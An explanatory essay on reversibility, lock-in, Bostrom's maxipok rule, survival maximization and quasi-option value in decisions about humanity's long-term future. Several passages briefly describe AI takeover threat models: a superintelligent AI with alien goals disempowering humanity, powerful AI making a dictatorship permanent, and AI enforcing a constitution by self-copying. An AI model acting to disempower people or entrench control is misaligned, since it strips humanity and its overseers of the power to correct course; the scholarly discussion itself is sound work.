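# Keeping Options Open Versus Maximizing Survival: Reversibility as a Decision Criterion

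## The choice between a safer world and a world that can still change course

A decision is reversible if people can undo it later. A decision criterion, or rule for ranking options, gives weight to reversibility when it ranks an option higher because people could still back out of it. Philosophers who study humanity's long-term future disagree about how much weight reversibility deserves, most sharply when keeping the ability to back out means accepting less safety.

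The choice is hard when humanity faces a small risk of extinction that governments could remove only by setting up a permanent arrangement, such as a constitution enforced strongly enough to defeat every attempt to amend it. Life under the arrangement would be tolerable, perhaps good, but its founders would settle certain questions for everyone who came after them, and they might settle some of them wrongly. If governments refuse, the small risk remains, but later people can still revise their institutions and values as they learn more. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) gives an example in which terrorists have advanced bioweapons and only a strong world government could stop them.

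Refusing the safer world looks reckless because extinction would also end the freedom to change course. Accepting it looks reckless too, because no later generation could repair a flaw that nobody noticed at the founding.

### Expected value and extinction

Comparing the two courses requires a way of ranking gambles. Most people in this debate use expected value, which is the average value of a course's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A course with a nine in ten chance of a future worth 100 units and a one in ten chance of a future worth nothing has an expected value of 90. Someone who ranks courses by expected value alone, with no extra dislike of gambling, is risk-neutral.

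The number depends on which probabilities are used. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, distinguishes an evaluator's own degrees of belief, the degrees of belief that the evidence supports, and objective chances. For practical decisions, Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, uses the best estimate available at the time. Before the first atomic test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the people who ran it had to act on what they knew then. The founders of an irrevocable arrangement would also have to act on the evidence available to them, while much of the case for keeping options open rests on evidence that has not come in yet.

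"Extinction" also needs a careful definition. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the concern is premature extinction. Greaves adds that the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* need not be a loss, because our descendants might evolve or engineer themselves into something else and still have the intelligence and capacity for feeling that, on her account, make humans special. She therefore settles on the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life, which is the danger the governments in the hard case want to remove.

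Not everyone agrees that such an end would be very bad. Greaves notes that this depends on how one values people who would otherwise never exist and how heavily one weighs suffering against happiness. The debate over reversibility is mostly among people who do think such an end would be enormously bad and want to know what else might matter on the same scale.

### Futures with survivors that are still catastrophes

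An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other event that permanently and drastically destroys humanity's long-term potential. Bostrom's 2002 definition is nearly the same, and much of it depends on the word "permanently". He classes a Nazi-style empire that lasted for a decade as extremely horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. If the same empire lasted forever, it would be an existential catastrophe, even though no single year under it would be any worse. So the concept that survival-minded thinkers use already includes a concern with reversibility.

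A stable global tyranny is the standard example of a catastrophe with survivors. Bostrom imagines an intolerant world government, perhaps founded on mistaken religious or ethical convictions, that is stable and achieves only a very small part of the good that an advanced civilization could. People continue to be born, perhaps in great numbers, but neither they nor anyone after them has any prospect of a much better life.

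Greaves offers a variant she calls "secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world and powerful AI makes its rule permanent, but only the inner circle knows this. Everyone else keeps resisting and hoping, which is reasonable given their evidence. On her preferred reading, the catastrophe happens at the takeover. If the subjects later learned the truth, they would be learning of a loss they had already suffered. In the sense that matters for reversibility, an option is a course people could in fact still take if they chose to, so overthrowing the regime is not an option for the resistance, even if its members sincerely believe it is.

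In the other example, MacAskill and Assadi describe a superintelligent AI with goals different from ours that disempowers humanity, fills the future with almost nothing of value, and conserves our species "as we have done with giant pandas". The humans in this scenario may be safe and well fed, but they have no say over anything large and no way to regain it. Greaves points out that even an AI takeover that caused human extinction need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

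In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of future they make permanent: a world without humans, a world where civilization has collapsed, or a dystopia where civilization survives. Extinction and tyranny fall under the same description because both permanently limit humanity to bad futures.

Greaves judges whether a loss is "drastic" by comparing it with the difference in expected value between humanity's future as it stands and immediate, painless extinction. On her definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of that difference. She mentions 90 percent as a possible cut-off and thinks 50 percent would also be reasonable, since the concept itself is vague about how large the fraction must be. Any cut-off will exclude some permanent losses. An irrevocable arrangement that made every later century slightly worse than it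 might have been would be permanent but not drastic, so it would not be an existential catastrophe. The governments in the hard case are considering an arrangement of this sort.

### Lock-in, maxipok and survival maximization

Lock-in occurs when civilization enters a state, or a course leading to one, that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. A society could lock in a decent constitution or a monstrous one, and people worry about lock-in partly because those who bring it about may not be able to tell which they have. A milder arrangement is a treaty that lapses unless its signatories reauthorize it every few decades, which preserves the option of letting it end. MacAskill and Assadi list such clauses among the things one could work for now.

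Two rules are alternatives to maximizing plain expected value. Maxipok, short for "maximize the probability of an okay outcome", is Bostrom's rule of thumb for impartial altruists. An okay outcome is one that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom calls maxipok a kind of satisficing rule, meaning that it sets a standard for good enough and ignores differences above it. He contrasts it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst case is best. No action can eliminate the risk of extinction, so the worst case of every action includes imminent extinction. He argues that a follower of maximin would therefore have to choose whatever is most enjoyable on the assumption that extinction is near.

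Survival maximization is the narrower rule of choosing whatever makes the continued existence of human-originating civilization most probable. MacAskill and Assadi, who formulate the rule without endorsing it, show how much it can differ from maxipok. Preventing an AI takeover is a leading priority for many people who follow maxipok. Someone who cared only about survival would not have the same reason to prevent it, because even if the AI killed every human, a civilization of human origin would continue in the form of the AI.

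The three criteria can disagree about an irrevocable arrangement that lowers the chance that civilization ends. A survival maximizer accepts it even if life under it is tyrannical. A follower of maxipok accepts it only if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than it raises the risk of permanent dystopia, but she ignores any lasting harm short of catastrophe. Someone who maximizes expected value has to estimate that lesser harm and weigh it against the value of reducing extinction risk, and may well refuse the arrangement.

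### How maxipok became the default, and who disputes it

Bostrom first stated maxipok in 2002, at the end of a survey of ways the human future might be cut short. He thought it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25 percent, and he complained that scholars had written more about the life-habits of the dung fly than about existential risks. He offered maxipok as "a prima facie suggestion" and said that there are other moral objectives. He thought it was useful for keeping people who wanted to help humanity from spending their effort on projects that merely felt good.

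The argument that gave the rule its force came a year later, in 2003. Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk should be priority "number one, two, three and four" for a total utilitarian, who judges a world by adding up the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. Each year of delay in settling other star systems wastes energy that could have supported an immense number of good lives, which seems to be a reason to put technological speed first. But galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades. Delay therefore loses a tiny fraction of the total, and an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so on this reckoning reducing existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

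In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) stated maxipok in the form people now usually discuss, as a rule for anyone pursuing the impartial good. He argued that, through this rule, reducing existential risk could serve as a strong practical guide for people with utilitarian concerns.

MacAskill and Assadi's January 2026 paper is the most direct challenge to Bostrom's maxipok rule. They agree with Bostrom that what matters most about our most important decisions is their effect on the long-term future, but they deny that avoiding existential catastrophe is the only effective way to improve that future. They think lock-in is at least as likely as extinction this century, partly because advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking each copy against the original. If so, people now alive may be able to influence which values and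 institutions become permanent, or delay the point at which any do. *Against Maxipok*, a short summary of the paper by its publisher, the research organisation Forethought, objects that in the world government case "we'd be saving the world in a way that makes it worse".

The 2003 argument does not settle this dispute, because it weighs catastrophe against delay. Delay is a temporary loss, which looks small if the future is long enough. But the harm from a permanent loss, such as an arrangement that makes every later century a little worse, grows with the length of the future, just as the harm of extinction does. An appeal to billions of years therefore no longer favours one side. Bostrom instead defends his position with the idea that likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, which would leave few of the middling permanent losses that MacAskill and Assadi have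 in mind.

### What an open option might be worth

Behind the quarrel over maxipok lie three different views of why anyone should keep options open at all.

Some people value options only as a means to survival. A society that can revise its institutions can also correct mistakes that might otherwise destroy it, so these people will often defend the same freedoms as everybody else. But they will give up those freedoms when they increase the risk of destruction. Their view is strongest if almost any civilization that lasts will end up close to the best it could be, because later generations would then have little to correct.

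Others hold that an open option has value of its own, which we can measure by how much extra catastrophe risk it would be worth running to keep it. They would refuse an irrevocable arrangement when the added extinction risk from refusing is small enough, and accept it when that risk is large. This view also fits proposals to aim for a flexible intermediate state of society, which MacAskill calls viatopia, instead of a finished utopia. The value of an open option presumably comes from the chance that later people will know better than we do and will act on what they know. If there is no such chance, keeping the option open would not justify any extra risk.

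Some people also think that no calculation can justify certain irreversible losses. They treat the power of later generations to govern themselves as something like a right, which present governments may not trade away for a reduction in risk, however large. But nearly every decision closes off some option, so they need to say which losses qualify. They also need an answer for cases where both choices risk an irreversible loss, since extinction is as irreversible as any constitution.

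## Which losses are irreversible, and which options count

Anyone who wants to protect humanity from irreversible losses has to say what "irreversible" means, but many writers who use the word don't. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 91 scientific articles that relied on either concept and found that about three quarters gave no definition. People use "irreversible" for losses that nobody could ever undo, losses that would cost too much to undo, and losses that somebody could undo but almost certainly never will.

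### Impossible, too expensive, or very unlikely

Human extinction is the clearest example of an irreversible loss, since nobody would remain to try to reverse it. Greaves points out that a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity down to the last atom, though the chance is far too small to plan around. By that standard, hardly any loss is strictly impossible to undo. When we call a loss physically irreversible, we usually mean that no one has a realistic way to reverse it.

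An extinct species seems to belong in the same class. Buhr and colleagues use extinction as an example of "categorical" irreversibility, where no return is possible on any timescale, but they note that promoters of de-extinction technologies claim they can overcome even this. If biologists could build a living mammoth from preserved DNA, whether the loss was reversible would depend partly on expense and partly on what exactly we had lost. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, separates the strict identity of a thing from the function it serves. An engineered animal that grazed the steppe as mammoths once did might restore the function, but people could still reasonably deny that it was a mammoth.

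Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, follows economists in calling an investment irreversible when the investor cannot recover its cost. Spending on advertising is irreversible in this sense. Buying office computers is partly irreversible, because they resell for much less than their purchase price, while buying bonds is reversible. A company can close a factory it has built, but it cannot get all its money back. Some environmental damage is also irreversible because of cost. Engineers may know how to repair it, but no government will pay for the repair.

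A stable tyranny is irreversible in a different sense, because its end is possible but extremely unlikely. The tyrant could resign tomorrow at no cost to the treasury, but the regime lasts because only people who want to keep it have the power to end it. Lock-in is irreversible in this sense. Irreversibility also depends on whose powers we consider, since the ruler can reverse what his subjects cannot.

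Whether a loss is irreversible also depends on the timescale. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, changed its definition between its fifth and sixth assessments. The fifth counted a change as irreversible if natural recovery took much longer than the change itself, while the sixth compared the recovery time with whatever period is of interest. A coup by a junta that seized power overnight and fell after thirty years would be irreversible by the older definition, but reversible by the newer one if we were interested in the next thousand years. The newer definition suits a debate about the long-term future better, partly because people have to say which period they mean. Buhr and colleagues report that two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguish a "political time horizon" of less than a century from an "ethical"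 one of 1,000 or 10,000 years.

People often use "irreversible" to judge a change as well as to describe it. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, separates the thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and asks whether each only describes a change or partly evaluates it. Buhr and colleagues find that environmental researchers often use the word as a warning. But an irreversible change can be good. The eradication of smallpox was meant to be permanent, and few people want the option of reversing it.

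### Why a plain rule against irreversible acts forbids everything

The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston III proposed a "reversibility maxim", under which people should not disturb an ecosystem in ways they could not later reverse. The maxim might seem to extend to all decisions, so that we should never do what we cannot undo.

Sunstein explains that the general rule is useless because it would forbid every course of action. Time runs in one direction, so every loss is irreversible in some sense. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he will never get the afternoon back. Doing nothing also causes irreversible losses. If a government delays drilling for oil in Alaska for five years, people will never have the oil during those five years. The rule would therefore forbid both drilling and waiting.

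The oil is still in the ground, so the delay has taken only a little time, but this conclusion depends on how we describe the act. Sunstein's example is a highway that a government builds in upstate New York in May. The government can tear the road up later, but it can never use that land for something else in May. Every act is irreversible if we describe it narrowly enough, while many are reversible under a broader description, and the rule does not specify which description to use.

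A follower of the rule could handle the tennis game by ignoring small losses, but cases with a large irreversible loss on each side are harder. Sunstein's example is climate policy. Greenhouse gases can stay in the atmosphere for centuries, which seems to be a reason to cut emissions at once. But firms and governments can't recover the money they spend on cutting emissions, and one way to burn less fossil fuel is to rely more on nuclear power, which has irreversible dangers of its own. He concludes that we often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", and that the right policy depends on how likely and how large the losses are on every side.

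The choice between a permanent world government and a continuing risk of extinction has the same form, so simply preferring reversible options cannot settle it.

### Attempts to repair the rule

The simplest way to exclude trivial cases is to count an irreversible change only if it is for the worse and fairly large. Sunstein gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth, which is irreversible but doesn't call for special precautions. Irreversibility then works as what he calls an amplifier, making a bad change worse if it is permanent. But this reduces the rule to little more than avoiding great harms and counting their duration. Sunstein concedes that it is no longer especially distinctive, and anyone who ranks options by expected value already counts duration.

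Verbruggen treats reversibility as a matter of degree. He defines it as the ability to maintain and restore how well a system works, on a scale that runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end. He considers how long an action's effects last, what it would cost to revoke the action, and whether anything could substitute for what was lost. Jones's tennis game does well on all three, since its effects are brief and he can work tomorrow instead. A locked-in tyranny does badly on at least two, but its "revoking cost" is ambiguous because it is close to nothing for the ruler and prohibitive for everybody else. Verbruggen also thinks cost-benefit analysis, which converts gains and losses into money and compares the totals, is useful for simpler decisions but falters for the most complex ones, where people face trade-offs that money does not capture.

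Sunstein distinguishes two conceptions of irreversibility. In the first, from environmental economics, an irreversible step gives up flexibility while there is still something to learn, so it can be worth paying a premium to avoid it. The size of that premium depends on what economists call quasi-option value. The second conception comes from environmental ethics. When people mourn an extinct species as gone forever, they mean that it was unique and different in kind from money or any other good. Sunstein stresses that this does not make the species infinitely valuable. He thinks the economic conception fits climate change best, and the ethical one fits the loss of species.

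The ethical conception is harder to use because it offers a way to think about a loss but no measure of how much to give up to prevent it. In a later paper, *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) describes some losses as irreparable because nothing anyone could do to restore the earlier situation would be enough, and adds that perhaps outsiders can never know whether a remedy is enough. A prosperous society that had permanently lost the power to govern itself might be an example. Its founders could point to its comforts, but they would find it very hard to know whether those made up for the loss.

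Both conceptions avoid triviality only because they count some lost options and not others. The economic one excludes options that no one will have reason to use, and the ethical one excludes those with good replacements. To apply either, we need a way to judge how much a set of options is worth.

### Putting a value on a menu

Economists and philosophers have studied which options count by comparing menus, which are sets of options from which somebody will later choose one. Imagine that a town owns a field and that in ten years its council will choose whether to build a school, a hospital or a toxic waste dump there. By then the town's population is equally likely to be mostly young or mostly old. The school would be worth 10 to a young town and 2 to an old one. The hospital would be worth 4 to a young town and 10 to an old one. The dump would poison the water supply and be worth −50 in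 either case.

The most direct way to compare menus is to count their items. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three modest-looking axioms imply this ranking. First, all single-item menus offer equal freedom, since none of them offers any choice. Second, a menu of two different items offers more freedom than a menu with just one of them. Third, adding the same new item to two menus never changes how they compare, a condition called independence.

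The field example shows how the proof works. The menus {hospital} and {dump} rank equally because neither offers a choice. If we add the school to both, independence implies that {school, hospital} and {school, dump} also rank equally. In the same way, swapping one item for another never changes a menu's rank, so any two menus of the same size rank equally. Adding an item to a single-item menu improves it, and independence extends this to menus of every size. One menu therefore offers more freedom than another exactly when it has more items.

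This result is odd because it makes a choice between a school and a poisoned water supply as free as a choice between a school and a hospital. Independence looks like the most vulnerable axiom. Pattanaik and Xu discussed its weakness themselves, using an example about travel. If someone can already travel in a blue car, a red car adds much less to her freedom than a train would, but independence does not allow for this difference.

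A second tradition values a menu by the use that people will make of it. Koopmans (1964), in *On Flexibility of Future Preference*, argued that a person who is unsure what she will want later has reason to keep several options open now. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, made this precise. He assumed that a larger menu is never worse than a smaller one contained in it. He also assumed that if adding some items to a menu brings no gain, adding them after the menu has grown brings no gain either. He proved that anyone who ranks menus consistently in this way ranks them as if by the formula

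V(A) = Σₛ max U(a, s).

Here A is the menu, a is an item on it, and s is a possible future state of the chooser's preferences. In each state she takes the best item on the menu, and the menu's value is the sum of the values of these choices. In the town's case we can weight each state by its probability, which gives the figures in the last column below.

| Menu for the field | Number of options | Expected value if the town commits now | Expected value if the council chooses later |
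|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital only | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| School or dump | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| School or hospital | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| School, hospital or dump | 3 | 7 | 10 |

Counting options ranks "school or dump" above "hospital only", but ranking by the value of the best use reverses the order. Counting also ranks the full menu above "school or hospital", although the dump adds no value. The difference between the last two columns is option value, which is 3 for "school or hospital" and 0 for "school or dump".

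The formula concerns people whose preferences may change, but some people keep options open because they cannot yet rank them. *On the aversion to incomplete preferences* (Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde, 2020) describes models of this second case, in which the inability to rank the options is temporary. This is closer to humanity's position if we delay because we do not yet know which kind of future would be best.

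In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), the political philosopher Ian Carter argues that options matter for more than the use people make of them. He says freedom has "non-specific" value, meaning value that does not depend on how good the particular things we are free to do are. One reason is that we do not know which freedoms will turn out to be useful. Another is that having choices may be part of living as a responsible agent. Carter proposes measuring the extent of the action open to a person in physical terms rather than simply counting options, which helps with the problem of deciding where one option ends and the next begins.

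Carter and Kreps disagree most clearly when the future is certain. Suppose the town knew that its population would be old, so that the council would certainly build the hospital. On Kreps's formula, the town would then lose nothing if the school were removed from the menu. On Carter's view, the town would still be less free, which would be a loss in one respect, even if a small one. The same disagreement arises over a locked-in society that happened to have ideal institutions. If options matter only for their use, such a society would lose nothing by being locked in.

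The best-use approach also assumes that the later chooser will choose well. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a waste contractor will have bribed the council by then. A bribed council would pick the dump if it could, but otherwise the council would decide sensibly. The full menu is now worth nine tenths of 10 plus one tenth of −50, which is 4. That is less than the value of committing to the hospital today, so the larger menu is worse than the smaller one, contrary to Kreps's assumption. The best policy is to rule out the dump permanently and leave the rest open, because this irreversible step protects the value of the remaining options.

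### Humanity's options

Options can't be counted when they are the possible futures of civilization. An essay that the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, published alongside a 2026 talk by Indy Johar argues for preserving "civilizational optionality", the room that civilization has to respond to what it cannot foresee. Because nobody can list the possible futures, the essay treats any collapse of that room as an "infinite downside" that no gain in stability could make up for. But then nobody can list the futures that a given policy closes either, and every policy closes some, including policies meant to preserve options. The essay's reasoning therefore assigns an infinite loss to every policy and, like the plain rule against irreversible acts, gives no basis for choosing among them.

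The essay is more persuasive about whose options are at stake. It contrasts the continuity of civilization with the options of all humanity, and notes that institutions, technologies, elites and archives could survive while most people lost every alternative way of living. Survival maximization gives no weight to that difference. The question of whose options count also arises between generations, since keeping an option open for our grandchildren may burden people alive now. *Assessing risk management interventions from the perspective of intergenerational justice* (2025), a paper on preserving options for later generations, lists how far into the future such justice extends as an open problem.

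It is also unclear whether the option to do something terrible should count. A world where any small group can make a pandemic has one more option now than a world where none can. But anyone who used that option to end civilization would remove all the others, so a count over the whole future could easily favour the world without it. On the best-use approach, the option to cause a catastrophe is worth nothing if people never use it and is a grave liability if they might. On Carter's view it adds to our freedom, though surely not enough to justify the danger. None of these views gives much reason to protect the option for its own sake. But the enforcement needed to remove it, such as a world government strong enough to stop bioterrorists, might also remove many good options.

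These questions affect the definition of existential catastrophe, which refers to humanity's long-term potential. Greaves considers three meanings of "potential". The first is the value of the best future still possible. On this reading, potential would almost never fall, because hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. Counting only realistic possibilities causes trouble too. She imagines a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humans die out, but that people have about a 1 percent chance of overthrowing. The best possible future is as good as it was before, although nearly everyone would call the takeover a catastrophe. Greaves argues that counting only "live" possibilities doesn't avoid the need to consider probability, because the difference between a live possibility and a bare one must be how probable each is.

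Her preferred reading identifies potential with expected value, calculated directly from those probabilities. Suppose that humanity's future before the takeover was worth 100 more in expectation than immediate extinction, that life under the dictatorship is worth no more than extinction, and that overthrowing it would restore the old prospects. The takeover then reduces the expected value from 100 to 1, a 99 percent loss that easily qualifies as an existential catastrophe. If the unlikely revolt later succeeds, Greaves would call it an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that raises the expected value of the future by a comparably large amount. So on this reading people can recover from an existential catastrophe, as long as the recovery was very improbable when the catastrophe happened.

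The remaining reading identifies potential with how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible policy. Greaves rejects it, since many of the futures we worry about are catastrophic precisely because humanity would not follow that policy. The problem is that this reading treats humanity as a single chooser. Under a dictatorship, humanity as a whole would still have excellent options because the dictators could step down, but that doesn't help their subjects, who cannot make that choice.

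Defining potential as expected value is a problem for those who value options in their own right, because expected value can collapse while every option stays open. In another of Greaves's cases, which she admits is unrealistic, a powerful sadist in the 21st century creates an astronomical number of people who live in constant torture. They outnumber everyone who could be expected to live after 2200, and they leave no descendants. The sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. The loss of expected value could be as great as the loss from extinction. Greaves suggests that we might exclude such cases by adding a condition of permanence to the definition, because the catastrophes people actually fear lower the value of the whole future. With that condition, the sadist's crime is not an existential catastrophe, however many people he tortures, because those born after 2200 can still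 do anything they could have done without him.

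## What it is worth to wait and learn before an irreversible decision

The town with the empty field lost nothing by letting its council choose later, but delay usually means losing something. A reservoir that opens ten years late, for example, supplies no water for those ten years. In the 1970s economists worked out how to weigh these losses against the value of what people might learn by waiting. They wrote about forests and highways, but the founders of an irrevocable world government would also have to decide whether to wait.

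### Why a good project may be worth postponing

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the choice between preserving a natural area and developing it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Cost-benefit analysts usually replaced each uncertain future benefit with its expected value and recommended a project if the total was positive. Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed that this method leads people to take irreversible steps too often when they could learn more about the value of those steps by waiting.

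Suppose a government can flood a valley to make a reservoir, which is worth 100 if built now and 90 if built in ten years. Biologists are studying a plant that grows only in the valley, and within ten years they will find out whether it yields an important drug. If it does, the preserved valley will be worth 160, and if it doesn't, the valley will be worth 20. The odds are even.

Waiting is worth 25 more than building now because a government that waits can respond to what the biologists find. It will keep the valley if the valley is worth 160, and otherwise it will build the reservoir late and get 90. These outcomes are equally likely, so waiting is worth 125 on average, compared with 100 for building now. Relative to building now, waiting gives the government an even chance of gaining 60 and an even chance of losing 10. An analyst who compares only the expected values of the reservoir,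 100, and the valley, 90 (the average of 160 and 20), recommends building now because that comparison leaves out the option to wait.

This is true even if the government does not dislike risk, since 125 is an expected value. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a short proof of the general result. If the government builds now, nothing it learns later can change what it gets, so the prospect of learning adds nothing to the value of building. If it waits, it can choose the better course in each case. By Jensen's inequality, the average result of doing so is at least as high as that of choosing one course for every case. The prospect of learning can therefore make waiting more attractive, but never building now.

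### Traeger's two-period model

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates the value of waiting into parts. In his model the chooser either acts in the first period (x₁ = 1) or holds off (x₁ = 0). Someone who holds off can still act in the second period (x₂ = 1) or not (x₂ = 0), but someone who has already acted is stuck with x₂ = 1. Welfare in the two periods is u₁ and u₂, and u₂ also depends on a fact θ that the chooser discovers between the periods. With E standing for expected value, acting now is worth

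V(1) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)].

The value of holding off depends on how much the chooser takes into account. A chooser who thinks that the decision is now or never, one who knows that she can act later but expects to learn nothing, and one who expects to learn θ first would calculate, respectively,

Vⁿ(0) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)],

Vᵖ(0) = u₁(0) + max E[u₂(0, x₂, θ)],

Vˡ(0) = u₁(0) + E[max u₂(0, x₂, θ)].

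Here "max" means the larger of the results for x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The formulas for Vᵖ and Vˡ differ only in the order of averaging and choosing. Without learning, the chooser averages first and then chooses the course with the better average, whereas with learning she chooses the better course in each case and then averages. In the valley, Vⁿ(0) and Vᵖ(0) are both 90, while Vˡ(0) is 125.

Traeger uses these values to define four quantities.

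| Quantity | Formula | What it measures | In the valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net present value (NPV) | V(1) − Vⁿ(0) | How much better acting now is than never acting | 100 − 90 = 10 |
| Simple option value (SOV) | Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0) | What the chance to act later adds if the chooser learns nothing | 90 − 90 = 0 |
| Quasi-option value (QOV) | Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0) | What learning adds if the chooser has held off | 125 − 90 = 35 |
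| Dixit-Pindyck option value (DPOV) | max{V(1), Vˡ(0)} − max{V(1), Vⁿ(0)} | How much better off the chooser is if she can wait and learn than if she must decide now or never | 125 − 100 = 25 |

A chooser who expects to learn should act now only if NPV exceeds QOV + SOV. In the valley, NPV is 10 and QOV + SOV is 35, so the government should wait. This rule is equivalent to comparing V(1) with Vˡ(0), because QOV and SOV together make up everything that a now-or-never comparison leaves out.

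A positive quasi-option value is not enough to justify waiting. In one of Traeger's examples, a company can pay 1 for an investment that will return either 4 or 0 with equal probability, so investing now has an NPV of 1. The company could instead wait one period and learn the return before deciding, but it would then have to discount the costs and returns by a factor β, which is less than 1. The simple option value is β and the quasi-option value is β/2, so waiting is better only if their sum is more than 1, which means β must be more than two thirds. If β is 0.6, the sum is 0.9, so the company should invest now, even though learning would be worth 0.3 if it waited.

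The Dixit-Pindyck value is named after the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who developed the comparison between investment projects and financial options. A firm with an investment opportunity is like an investor who holds a call option, who may buy a share at a fixed price but need not. Fisher (1997) argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the Dixit-Pindyck value and the quasi-option value are formally equivalent. Traeger disagrees, and in the valley the two values do differ, since one is 25 and the other 35. Fisher's proof subtracts the value of the decision without learning from its value with learning, and cancels the terms they share. That works if waiting is the best course in both cases. In the valley, a government that expected to learn nothing would build now, so the terms do not cancel.

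The Dixit-Pindyck value is simpler for deciding whether to act, because a positive value always means that waiting is better. The quasi-option value is more useful for finding out how much of the case for waiting comes from learning.

### What the value of waiting depends on

The valley example assumes that the biologists are certain to have an answer in ten years. If the probability is only q, waiting is worth 90 + 35q, which is more than 100 only if q is above two sevenths, or about 29 percent. This matters for the largest decisions, because it is much easier to predict when a drug trial will produce results than when humanity will know more about how to govern itself. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its cost-benefit analysis manual, states that there is nothing to gain by delay if nobody can resolve the uncertainty.

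The possible values of the valley also have to differ enough for learning the true one to justify the delay. If the preserved valley were worth either 100 or 80 with even odds, the average would still be 90, but waiting would be worth only 95, the average of 100 from preserving the valley and 90 from building the reservoir later. The government should then build now, because the reservoir is worth 100 if built immediately. With these reservoir values and even odds on two valley values that average 90, waiting is better only if the higher value is above 110. The example also leaves out any risk of catastrophe during the ten years, which would lower the value of waiting.

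The same reasoning counts against permanent preservation. The OECD considers a forest that a government could clear for farming, and finds that waiting is better than committing to preserve the forest forever as long as there is some chance that farming will prove more valuable. Preserving the valley for now has an expected value of 125, compared with 90 for protecting it with a law that nobody could repeal. People who want to keep humanity's options open therefore have a reason to be wary of permanent bans as well as permanent projects, though it may be a weak one if the ban covers something that nobody will ever have good cause to do.

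Quasi-option value is easy to confuse with an older idea that economists also call option value, which Burton Weisbrod proposed in 1964. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Option value* describes it as people's willingness to pay to keep a public park available even though they will probably never visit. The OECD defines it more exactly as the most people would pay before they know what will happen, minus the benefit they can expect on average. This option value depends on risk aversion, can be negative, and has nothing to do with learning. Quasi-option value is never negative, and it matters as much to a risk-neutral chooser as to anyone else.

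### How large the value has been in practice

Economists have rarely measured quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann calculated it for a partly hypothetical case about a wild relative of corn that botanists had found in a remote part of the Mexican state of Jalisco. Because the plant is perennial, a successful cross with commercial corn might have made the crop cheaper to grow. Clearing the site before anyone had found the plant would have destroyed that chance. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25 percent probability that preserving the site would bring any future benefit, and a 90 percent probability that developing it would. The expected future benefits, on an annual basis, were $0.763 billion for preservation and $3.111 billion for development. Even with odds that favoured development, the option value was $0.328 billion, so development was justified only if its immediate benefits exceeded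 those of preservation by more than that amount. The figure depends on the assumed probabilities, and Fisher and Hanemann did not present it as a full empirical estimate.

The OECD describes a 2002 study of tropical forests in Costa Rica by Erwin Bulte and colleagues, which found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation. But quasi-option value affected the decision considerably less than more ordinary questions did, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world and how fast those benefits will grow as forests become scarcer. An earlier study had a consistent result, though the OECD thinks there is too little evidence to say whether this is general.

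Surveys of what people would pay suggest a larger effect. Jay Corrigan, Catherine Kling and Jinhua Zhao asked people about improving the water quality of Clear Lake in Iowa. Those who agreed to pay now would give up the chance to spend a year learning how much the improvement was worth to them. The researchers estimated that people implicitly wanted compensation for giving up that chance equal to more than 75 percent of the average amount they would pay. The sample was small, at 158 people, and the survey measured how much people said they valued a chance to learn, which may differ from how much learning would have improved their decisions. In a similar survey, residents of a Sardinian city placed a significant premium on cautious plans for a nearby wetland when the researchers told them there was more to learn about it.

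None of these figures shows how much it is worth to keep humanity's institutions open to revision, since a lake can be cleaned up next year and its neighbours know roughly what a clean lake is like. The OECD also quotes a warning by the economist Myrick Freeman and his co-authors against treating quasi-option value as a separate benefit to add to a list. It is the gain from making decisions in a better order, so anyone who has already compared acting now with waiting and learning doesn't need to calculate it separately. Someone who estimated the value of a flexible future by assuming that later people would learn and choose well, and then added quasi-option value, would count the same gain twice.

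### When learning favours the less flexible choice

The 1974 result holds when the choice is all or nothing, or when benefits rise linearly with the size of the project. It is less certain when people can also choose the project's size. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, notes that some conclusions about option value need modification when partial development is possible. A society can also lock itself in partially, for example by making its constitution harder, but not impossible, to amend.

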